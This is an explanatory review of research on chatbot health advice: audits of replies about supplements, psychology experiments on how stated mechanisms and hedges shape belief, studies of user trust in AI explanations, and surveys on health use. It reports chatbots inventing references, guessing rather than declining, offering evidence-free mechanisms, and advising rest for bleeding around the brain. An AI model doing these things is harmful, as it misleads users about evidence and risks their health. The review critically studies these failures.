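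Some common ways of grading chatbot replies may reward a mechanism given without evidence. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, an audit of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, used four standard instruments for assessing the quality of health information. One of them, DISCERN, is a 16-question checklist for written information about treatments. One question is whether the text describes how each treatment works, so a reply earns points for its mechanism whether or not the treatment works. Another question is about areas of uncertainty, so a careful grader could deduct points there, but the total score would not show this.

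*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* describes a similar approach in an audit of advice for female marathon runners. Under "depth of information", it records how often each model's replies mentioned particular points across ten runs. For one question, these included foot-strike haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells as a runner's feet hit the ground. This is reasonable to include in advice to runners, but a checklist of biological points favours the model that supplies the most biology, and a model can do that without mentioning any trials.

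Counting bare mechanisms would not be difficult. For each reply, a grader would note whether it gives a mechanism, whether it states what trials in people have found, and whether that statement is right. The Tokyo team's 900 saved replies would be an easy place to start, but the count would probably be too low because every question asked whether the supplement was effective, which prompted a verdict. The audit would also need questions that ask *how* a supplement might work.

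### What the graders decide, and which models they graded

All of these results depend on the graders' judgement. The two Tokyo physicians agreed fairly well on how to label the replies, with kappa values (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.70 for Copilot and 0.72 for ChatGPT. But their agreement doesn't show that they applied the right standard. For example, the researchers marked as false ChatGPT's statement that the omega-3 fats DHA and EPA may reduce cardiovascular risk, because they believed no evidence supports it. Large trials have produced conflicting results on this, and other physicians might have accepted the statement.

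The Tokyo researchers also asked each question only once per model or setting. In the tests with Cochrane reviews, repeating the same question changed a model's conclusion about a quarter of the time. A gap of three percentage points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is therefore too small to interpret.

Poor reporting makes comparisons harder still. Researchers published at least 137 studies of chatbots' health advice within a year of ChatGPT's release (Huo, 2025). Most did not give enough information to identify the model tested, and fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date or the number of prompts. The audits of supplements and stem cells are better reported in most respects, but they tested old models. Tiller and colleagues used free versions from February 2025, and the newest model in the Tokyo audits dates from 2024.

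Audits published later in 2026 cover newer models, mostly on other subjects. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, blinded graders assessed three models' replies to patients' questions about respiratory disease, 150 from each model. They judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies clinically acceptable, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for Grok 4.1. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7%, 5.3% and 7.3% of the replies, respectively. These figures look far better than those in the *BMJ Open* audit, but the two audits used different subjects, questions and grading scales, so comparing them can't show how much the models have improved.

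*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a small audit of chatbot replies to questions about a wrist injury. Four of 11 replies from Copilot and four of 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained inaccurate or misleading statements, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. None of the 44 replies gave harmful advice.

Some models from late 2025 still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* describes tests of three such models on questions about a common skin condition. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves readers with less to check but also gives them less false reassurance.

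No published audit appears to have put supplement questions to the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The firm Artificial Analysis has tested how often these models guess, using general questions on many subjects. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a share of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

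Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times if it erred at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, while the second would give one or two wrong answers and decline the rest if it erred at Gemini 4 Argon's. Nobody has shown that this difference carries over to health questions, but if it does, it is large enough to affect how many false facts a user sees.

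Reducing guessing would do much less to prevent bare mechanisms, because a model that explains how garlic might reduce appetite may have learned each step from published research.

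## How a stated mechanism changes what readers believe

A chatbot may say that garlic helps with obesity because its strong flavour reduces appetite, so people eat less, without giving any evidence that people who take garlic lose weight. Readers seem to judge such a claim by whether they can see how it would work, which is easier than judging whether it does, and to treat an explanation they can follow as probably true. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies that used advertisements, news articles and quiz questions written by people. Experiments with AI-written explanations are newer.

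### Following an explanation raises confidence in it

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), by the psychologist Derek Koehler, reviews experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or imagined it happening, and then became more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it accounts for the evidence. In his account, this assumption changes how they picture the problem, weigh the evidence and search for more, in ways that favor the hypothesis over other possibilities.

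On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. One such task is to suppose that an herb helps memory and explain why it would, because anyone who works out an answer spends a few minutes treating the herb as effective.

Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for something increases people's confidence in it, though the effect might be weaker for readers than for people who invent the explanation themselves, because reading takes less work. Readers are also poor judges of how much they have understood. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, describe how people overestimate their understanding of even ordinary devices such as zips. Readers who do this are unlikely to notice when an account of curcumin doesn't explain how it gets from the gut to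 the brain.

Irrelevant details can make an explanation more persuasive. In a 2008 experiment, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good explanations of human behaviour and circular ones, which only restated the finding in other words. Some versions also included irrelevant neuroscience. Schoenherr and Thomson (2021) report in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* that novices found explanations more believable with the added neuroscience, while experts were more likely to ignore it. A 2014 study found the effect again after accounting for what people already believed about the topic.

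The related claim that pictures of brain scans make an explanation more convincing has weaker support. A large 2013 study tested it online and on paper, with students and the general public, and failed to reproduce the effect. Schoenherr and Thomson are also cautious about the effect of words about the brain. Mentioning the brain may call up a vivid image or suggest that a credible scientist supports the claim, and either could persuade readers who ignore the mechanism.

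*Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint, Leek and Jager, 2018) reports a much larger experiment, run as a quiz in an online data analysis course. Students read that researchers had taken a random sample of people, found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer, and claimed that the two were related in the wider population. Some students, chosen at random, also read one sentence saying the researchers thought this was because smoke contains carcinogens such as arsenic and benzene, which make lung cells cancerous. All the students then had to name the type of analysis. The right answer was "inferential", which the course had defined as describing an association in a larger population.

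In one group of 5,088 students whose four options included "causal", 16.6% chose it without the extra sentence and 31.8% chose it with the sentence. In a later run of the course, with 437 students, the figures were 14.3% and 34.2%. The sentence contained no new data and began with the hedge "we think". The course had recently taught these students the difference between the two kinds of analysis.

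The example exaggerates the problem because smoking does cause lung cancer, and Myint and colleagues expect a less familiar link would have produced a smaller effect. The students were also classifying an analysis, so some may have taken the sentence as a clue to what the researchers were trying to show. About 60% of those who saw the sentence still answered correctly.

### Empty explanations and real ones

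*Are Technological Terms Seductive?* (Saporta, 2020) compared a bare product claim with the same claim plus different kinds of explanation. In one example, the bare claim was that an air purifier purifies the air at home. One version added a real mechanism, that the device reduces dust particles. Another added a *pseudo-explanation*, which is phrased like a mechanism but could apply to almost any product, such as "by applying a special algorithm". A third added a specific mechanism that conflicts with what most people know, that the device reduces humidity.

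In the first experiment, 77 students rated five products of this kind. In the second, 100 students rated four products that worked by less familiar means, including a sleep supplement and drops for the immune system. The specific mechanisms given for these four products were either true or false, and few readers would have known which. The sleep supplement, for instance, supposedly balanced either melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate sleep, or aldosterone, which regulates salt. The table gives the average willingness to buy, on a scale from 1 to 6.

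| Added to the claim | Familiar mechanisms | Unfamiliar mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.12 | 2.91 |
| Pseudo-explanation | 3.21 | 2.93 |
| Mechanism that clashes with common knowledge | 3.30 | – |
| Mechanism that fits common knowledge | 3.64 | – |
| False mechanism | – | 3.44 |
| True mechanism | – | 3.35 |

Pseudo-explanations had no detectable effect in either experiment. When a separate group of 99 students compared them with specific mechanisms, they picked the mechanism as more explanatory about 73% of the time, so readers can tell some empty explanations from real ones. A specific mechanism did raise willingness to buy, but for unfamiliar products a false mechanism raised it as much as a true one. The false mechanisms also gave readers a stronger sense of understanding (4.08 against 3.68). Students' scepticism of advertising made no detectable difference to how they responded.

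Saporta relied on Wikipedia to decide which mechanisms were true, and at least one label looks doubtful. The "true" mechanism for the immune drops was that they increase cortisol, but doctors prescribe cortisol and similar drugs to suppress the immune system. If the label is wrong, the error somewhat supports the study's argument.

These effects are small, about half a point on the scale, and participants spent no money. In the first experiment, the gap between the fitting mechanism and the clashing one (3.64 against 3.30) would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. The second experiment gives stronger evidence, because both kinds of specific mechanism scored clearly higher than the bare claim and the pseudo-explanation.

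The pattern suggests that readers check a mechanism by comparing it with what they already know. In Saporta's analysis of the first experiment, how well the mechanism fit that knowledge accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. This comparison helps readers spot the problem with a device said to clean the air by drying it, but it is of little use for a mechanism involving aldosterone if they know nothing about the hormone.

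A fluent rationale built from true parts can instead pass the check because its steps do fit. Many readers have heard that inflammation is bad, that antioxidants are good and that plaques in the brain have something to do with Alzheimer's disease, and the case for curcumin agrees with all of this. The problems with the case are that curcumin reaches only tiny levels in the blood and that its trials have been disappointing, but a reader who examines only the steps has no reason to think of either.

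Saporta suggests that advertisers often settle for "a new formula" because finding the specific mechanism, understanding it and describing it briefly takes considerable effort. Readers already discount such empty phrases, but a chatbot can write a brief, specific mechanism for any product in seconds.

### When an article explains that a treatment is implausible

If a plausible mechanism makes people more willing to believe a claim, an absurd one should make them less willing. Thompson and Radell tested this with 600 readers, about half of them students. Each read a short news article about a new psychotherapy for weight loss. Half read about cognitive behavioural therapy, an established talking treatment that can help people lose weight. The other half read about "psychic reinforcement therapy", a treatment the researchers had invented, which supposedly used telepathy to send dieting messages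 into people's minds.

Each article had three versions. One described a study still in progress, one reported a positive and statistically significant result, and one reported the same result and then quoted the researchers on how to interpret it. In the psychic article, the researchers said the therapy had no sound scientific basis and the result was probably a fluke. Readers then rated how likely it was that the therapy worked.

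When given no result, readers rated the established therapy at 53.8% on average and the psychic one at 47.8%. A positive result raised these ratings to 69.2% and 63.1%. In both cases, the difference between the therapies was too small for the data to show whether it was real. The explanation of why the psychic therapy was implausible lowered its rating to 48.5%.

That is almost exactly the level of belief among readers who had seen no result. The explanation cancelled the effect of one dubious trial but didn't change readers' starting belief, which was the larger problem. Even after the psychic therapy's own researchers had disowned the result, only 37% of readers rated the therapy at 30% or lower, up from 16% without the explanation. The change in readers' willingness to try the therapy or recommend it to a friend was even less clear. It fell from 6.4 to 5.7 on an eight-point scale, and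 Thompson and Radell found some evidence that the version of the article had no effect on this measure.

Experience with statistics made no detectable difference. This isn't very surprising, since people in a statistics course learn how to read a significant result but little about which treatments make biological sense. Belief in psychic powers did make a difference, but even readers who had little of it rated the therapy at 52% after a positive result, compared with 34% without one.

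The wording of the question may have inflated all these ratings. It asked for a judgement "based on the information in the article", so some readers may have set aside what they knew about telepathy. The experiment also paired a good-looking trial with an absurd mechanism, whereas a herb usually comes with a plausible mechanism and poor trials or none. Explaining why a mechanism is implausible can't help people reading about the herb. Other researchers have more directly tested ways to weaken belief in useless remedies.

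### False claims in scientific style

A mechanism in a chatbot's reply usually comes with other marks of science, such as technical terms and a formal tone. Kuru and Zhang, in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, August 2026), tested a combination of such features on 900 adults in Singapore. Participants read false claims about the dangers of either COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. Some versions made the claims in plain language with no supporting evidence. Others had a formal tone, a structured argument, invented statistics wrongly interpreted as showing causation, and a table of results. Half of the versions ended with an accusation, partly in capital letters, that the media and drug companies were censoring the facts. A control group read about the rules of baseball.

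On a scale from 0 to 1, plain false claims scored 0.10 lower in credibility than the baseball text. The scientific style, without the accusation of censorship, raised their credibility by 0.09, a small gain that brought them about level with the baseball text. Kuru and Zhang had expected the accusation to help, but it made the claims less believable and removed most of the advantage of sounding scientific.

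Most of the gain in credibility came from the vaccine texts, but those texts had no detectable effect on how risky people thought vaccines were or whether they planned to get vaccinated. The texts about modified food raised perceived risk, and the scientific version without the accusation also made people less willing to eat it. People who were confident with numbers seemed more open to the scientific version of the vaccine claims, but Kuru and Zhang treat this finding as provisional.

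The experiment can't isolate the effect of a mechanism because it tested mechanisms together with other features, such as statistics and tone. Kuru and Zhang combined them deliberately, since real pseudoscience rarely has the statistics without the tone, and they accept that the effect can't be attributed to any single feature. The claims also warned of harm, and readers may respond differently to claims that promise a benefit.

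### The case for explaining mechanisms

Explaining the mechanisms behind good health advice can also help people. In *Theory-based explanation as intervention*, Weisman and Markman (2017) review four cases and argue that a short, well-chosen explanation of why a behaviour works persuades people better than a list of facts and instructions.

The most impressive evidence comes from Hong Kong after the 2003 SARS epidemic. Children aged about eight to ten learned either a standard programme on colds and flu, which included a list of dos and don'ts, or one that explained viruses as living things that survive for hours on cool surfaces and can infect people only while alive. Before the lessons, 14% of the children washed their hands before packing crackers for others to eat. Afterwards, researchers asked them to fold paper napkins for a party. The share who washed their hands was still 14% in the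 standard group but was 41% among the children who had learned how viruses survive, although the lessons had not mentioned napkins.

In another case, preschool children heard five short books explaining that different foods contain different invisible nutrients, which blood carries around the body. They then chose more vegetables at snack time than children who had heard books recommended by the US Department of Agriculture. These are the only two of the four cases that measured behaviour. The vaccination case measured attitudes, and it isn't really about mechanisms, because material on the dangers of measles and similar diseases persuaded the parents.

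In the remaining case from Weisman and Markman, adults read about how antibiotics work and why stopping a course early lets the hardier bacteria survive and multiply, producing infections that resist treatment. Asked what they would do if they felt better after a few days, 76% said they were unlikely to lower their dose, compared with 63% of people who saw only the package insert and 48% of people who saw the insert and explored a website from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The groups had about 40 people each, but those who read the explanation did better across a range of scenarios.

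Six months after that review appeared, a paper in the *BMJ* challenged the mechanism. The University of Brighton (2017) quotes its lead author, the infectious disease specialist Martin Llewelyn, as saying that evidence does not support the belief that stopping early increases resistance, and that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary raises the risk. Some patients do need long courses, and Ross notes in *Is the "full course of antibiotics" full of baloney?* that bloodstream infections may take several weeks to treat. But the explanation that had worked so well was in serious doubt as a general account of resistance. Weisman and Markman had even listed a CDC statement about antibiotic overuse among the details that might put people off finishing the course.

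This case doesn't refute them, but it shows that an explanation can be just as persuasive when its central step is shaky, which agrees with what Saporta found for sleep supplements. They recommend giving the minimum needed to understand the causal link and glossing over the rest, and they count it as a strength that people who have grasped a coherent theory are harder to sway with conflicting information. Both make sense for hand-washing, where the benefit is well established. For an unproven supplement, though, the details left out may include the failed trials, and a reader who has grasped the theory may then dismiss those trials.

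### Whether readers notice and remember "may"

Chatbots often hedge when they describe a remedy, as ChatGPT did with "may help" in the Tokyo audit. Whether this protects readers depends on how they interpret "may" and how long they remember it.

Readers do notice hedging at first. The British Psychological Society (BPS, 2017) describes experiments in which Rachel Adams and colleagues asked people how strongly different headlines implied causation. People rated direct statements such as "makes" strongest and "can make" slightly weaker. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and much weaker, about as strong as a statement of correlation or even weaker. By this measure, "garlic can reduce appetite" is a much stronger claim than "garlic may reduce appetite", although a writer might use either.

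However, a rating on a par with correlation does not show that readers avoid inferring causation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" tended to infer that X causes Y. The two findings are compatible because people can rank a cautious sentence below a blunt one when they compare the two, yet still draw a causal conclusion from the cautious one when they read it alone.

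Readers may also learn little about the quality of the evidence from vague hedges. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* reports a randomised trial of different wordings. It suggests that the versions may have differed too subtly and that stronger wording may be necessary. It also cites a study in which words such as "might" and "suggest" did not affect how strong physicians thought a guideline's recommendation was.

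Hedging can even make readers trust a source more. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news about cancer research, such as a study of whether lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. When the scientist who had done the research acknowledged its limitations, the students found both the scientist and the journalist more trustworthy. That added trust is reasonable when a researcher names a real weakness in a study, but an AI model's reply could earn some of it by saying "may" in every sentence without naming any weakness.

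Caveats also tend to get lost as people pass a claim on. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) took 312 press releases from nine British press offices and, for a random selection, suggested more cautious claims, an explicit statement of what the study could show, or both. When a release carried such a statement, only 20% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with none when it didn't. Press offices decided whether to include the statement, so this comparison was not randomised. When stories were compared by what had been randomly suggested, the figures were 15% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Journalists had little to gain by dropping the caveats, since cautious releases got as much coverage as others, and Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering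 interest* that caveats did not make readers less interested.

Specialist news can also overstate research findings. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* compared 176 reports on the website of a German medical journal with the studies they described. It judged that 31% of the reports made a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion, while 14% made a weaker one. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised medical abstracts, others summarised those summaries, and errors accumulated over successive versions.

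All of this concerns what people write with the source in front of them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who read about a remedy still remember the "might" and "could" a week later, when they are in a shop. There is some reason to expect that they don't. Weisman and Markman cite research showing that people remember information better when it fits into a coherent structure. The steps of a mechanism fit together in this way, so a reader who remembers that garlic reduces appetite can work out the claimed weight loss. But nothing in the mechanism helps the reader remember that the first step was only a possibility.

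A simple experiment could test whether a hedge has a lasting effect on what readers believe. Researchers could give one group an account saying that garlic "may reduce appetite" and another an account saying that it "reduces appetite", then ask both groups, immediately and a week later, whether garlic helps people lose weight. If the groups differed at first but agreed a week later because the cautious group had moved towards the confident one, the hedge's effect would have worn off within a week.

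## How people judge and act on chatbot health explanations

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 22% said they use them for information about treatments, which corresponds to more than 50 million people. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.8 percentage points. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, 48% find it somewhat helpful, and 5% find it of little or no help.

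KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, got similar figures from 1,343 adults a few months earlier. Of these adults, 32% had used AI for health information in the past year, and 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments for a physical condition. Neither poll measured how many people ask AI how an unproven remedy might work, so that number is unknown.

A reader who finds an explanation helpful may still not act on it. Someone can believe that a herb protects memory without planning to take it, or plan to take it and never buy any. Most experiments have measured belief, while others have measured intention by asking people what they would do. Evidence about what people actually did comes mainly from self-reports in surveys and from individual cases.

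### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the experiment that most directly compares different kinds of AI explanation. High school graduates recruited online each judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like a patient reading about an enzyme.

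The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the third saw arguments for and against it. The fourth saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), and the fifth saw a summary of the trace.

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers a user judged correct that were in fact wrong. For health claims, it is also useful to know what share of the wrong answers people accepted, which follows from the published figures:

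wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers judged correct × false trust) ÷ share of all answers that were wrong

People who saw an argument for the answer judged 66.0% of the answers to be correct, but 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so they accepted about 58% of the wrong ones (0.660 × 0.439 ÷ 0.5).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
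|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw a one-sided argument and the fewest when they saw both sides. By Palod and colleagues' own measure, however, the group that saw no explanation did worst. The researchers write that explanations raised false trust above that group's level, but their table shows the opposite. In a footnote, they suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer that came without an explanation.

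The two measures differ because the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. People therefore believed more wrong answers, but those made up a smaller share of all the answers they believed.

For unproven remedies, the number of false claims people accept may matter more, because most such claims could be false. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are false and that people accept them at the rates in the table. With no explanation, they would believe 548 claims, 488 of them false. With a one-sided argument, they would believe 596, 522 of them false. False trust, the share of believed claims that are false, would be almost the same (89% and 88%), but the argument would lead people to believe 34 more false claims and only 14 more true ones.

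These rates are very uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The largest gap between groups was the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided arguments. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −3 to 25 points if every judgement is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant made four of these judgements. The problems also had definite answers and no connection to anyone's health. Someone hoping for a cure may read an argument less sceptically than someone paid to spot errors.

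The experiment also shows that people can find an explanation helpful when it has barely improved their judgement, which is a reason not to read too much into the Pew figures on helpfulness. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding the AI's answer 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgements were right only 55.8% of the time, slightly better than guessing. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right 66.7% of the time. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so the ratings don't show that finding a trace helpful caused the errors.

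### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), describes a larger experiment with 308 US adults. The researchers chose general-knowledge questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot test had answered correctly, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table applies Palod and colleagues' measure to the published averages.

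| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

The explanation again raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more for the right ones. Agreement with wrong answers rose by about 5 points, close to the 4 points in the science experiment. Neither study was large enough to rule out chance for an effect that small, but both found an increase, which fits the older psychological finding that explanations make people more confident in what they explain.

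Participants thought explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 on average on a seven-point scale. Explanations also reduced their interest in asking more. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when the answer came with one. For someone reading about a herb, the natural follow-up is whether anyone has tested it in people, and a satisfying explanation of how it affects an enzyme may make them less inclined to ask.

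Adding sources to a wrong answer cut agreement with it by 10 points, but adding both sources and an explanation cut it by only about 1 point. Chatbots that cite sources normally explain their answers too. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas nearly a quarter of the chatbots' links in the stem cell audit led to businesses selling treatments.

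Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. In one contradictory explanation, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised ones because only three explanations contradicted themselves, and they concerned different questions from the consistent ones.

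Checking for contradictions would do little to expose a misleading account of a mechanism, such as the one for curcumin, which is consistent and misleads only by omission.

Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may not help people judge its answers much better. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people submitted the same wrong answer in 9 of them. They then tried the questions again after seeing suggested follow-ups, such as asking the chatbot why its answer might be wrong. Their final answers changed in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

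### A friendly chatbot that is wrong about ginger

A chatbot's manner can affect belief separately from its arguments. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026). They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

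Participants found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to think of a conversational system as a machine that lacks intuition and can't make subjective judgements. The result concerns how credible people found a claim and doesn't show that anyone would refuse chemotherapy. The average credibility rating can also rise while most people still disbelieve the claim.

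The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw no verification tool, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was compulsory for one group and optional for another, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

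In the optional group, people who clicked may already have been suspicious, so comparing them with people who didn't click may exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but few commercial chatbots would make users check every answer. Each of the eight combinations of style and tool had about 60 participants, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure a small one precisely. The tool told people whether evidence supported the claim. A tool that catches a bare mechanism would be harder to build, because published evidence may support every sentence in it.

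### Deciding what to do about symptoms

In all these experiments, participants judged answers that someone else had prepared. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 study by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, instead had people use a chatbot themselves to decide how to respond to a medical problem. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They chose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three groups, assigned at random, used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

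When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

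Bean and colleagues traced some of the loss to what people told the chatbot. They read 30 conversations, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing their symptoms, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

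More of the loss came at the end of the conversation. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but at least roughly half of these correct suggestions were missing from the user's final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident."

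Participants weren't ill and only said what they would do. A person with a real headache might have been more careful or more frightened. The task was about diagnosis and urgency, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an explanation of how a herb works. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions and clearer advice. Bean and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that higher scores on medical tests will necessarily lead users to better decisions.

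The results are still a reason for caution about audits of chatbot replies, because these audits don't measure what readers do with the replies. Simulated users don't solve this problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. A chatbot could therefore pass an audit by mentioning that a remedy's trials had failed, even if many readers remembered only how the remedy was supposed to work.

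### What people say they did

Surveys ask people about their actual behaviour, but usually in broad terms. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

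With so few chatbot users in the sample, the true share who follow the advice could easily be anywhere from a little over a third to 60%. Following "advice" also includes both seeing a doctor at a chatbot's suggestion and buying a supplement because of what it said about antioxidants. Still, the low rate of checking matters, because if a chatbot leaves out a failed trial, readers can learn of it only by looking elsewhere.

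A doctor's appointment is one chance to learn that a chatbot's health explanation is unproven. In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later saw a doctor or other health professional. Young adults were less likely to do so. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for this purpose and 21% had used it without following up, so nearly six in ten of the young users did not see a professional. Many of them may have had minor questions that needed no appointment. But among all AI health users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

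People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they use it for health advice. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) covers a survey of 5,001 Canadians commissioned by the Canadian Medical Association. Only 27% trusted AI to provide accurate health information, but about 38% had used ChatGPT for treatment advice. If both figures refer to everyone surveyed, at least 11% of respondents had used ChatGPT for treatment advice without trusting AI to provide accurate health information.

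In that survey, people who followed AI advice were five times as likely to report that it had harmed their health. This is hard to interpret. A large ratio is unsurprising because people who didn't follow the advice had little opportunity to be harmed by it. Seriously ill people may also be both more willing to try a chatbot's suggestions and more likely to get worse. The survey didn't use a random sample or verify any of the reported harms. By April, the claim had changed. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), the association's president attributed the fivefold increase to following advice from "online sources" and described the outcome as "self-harm", perhaps by mistake.

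That second report covers a survey of 645 Canadian doctors, which found that doctors had intervened after patients followed false or misleading health information from the internet, including from AI. This is better evidence that people act on bad information, because doctors see the consequences directly, but it doesn't separate chatbots from the rest of the internet. None of the figures from these surveys show how many people tried a remedy because a chatbot had explained how it might work.

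### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of a person acting on a chatbot's answer. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him on psychiatric grounds. Doctors could document the harm in detail, but not the chatbot conversation that preceded it.

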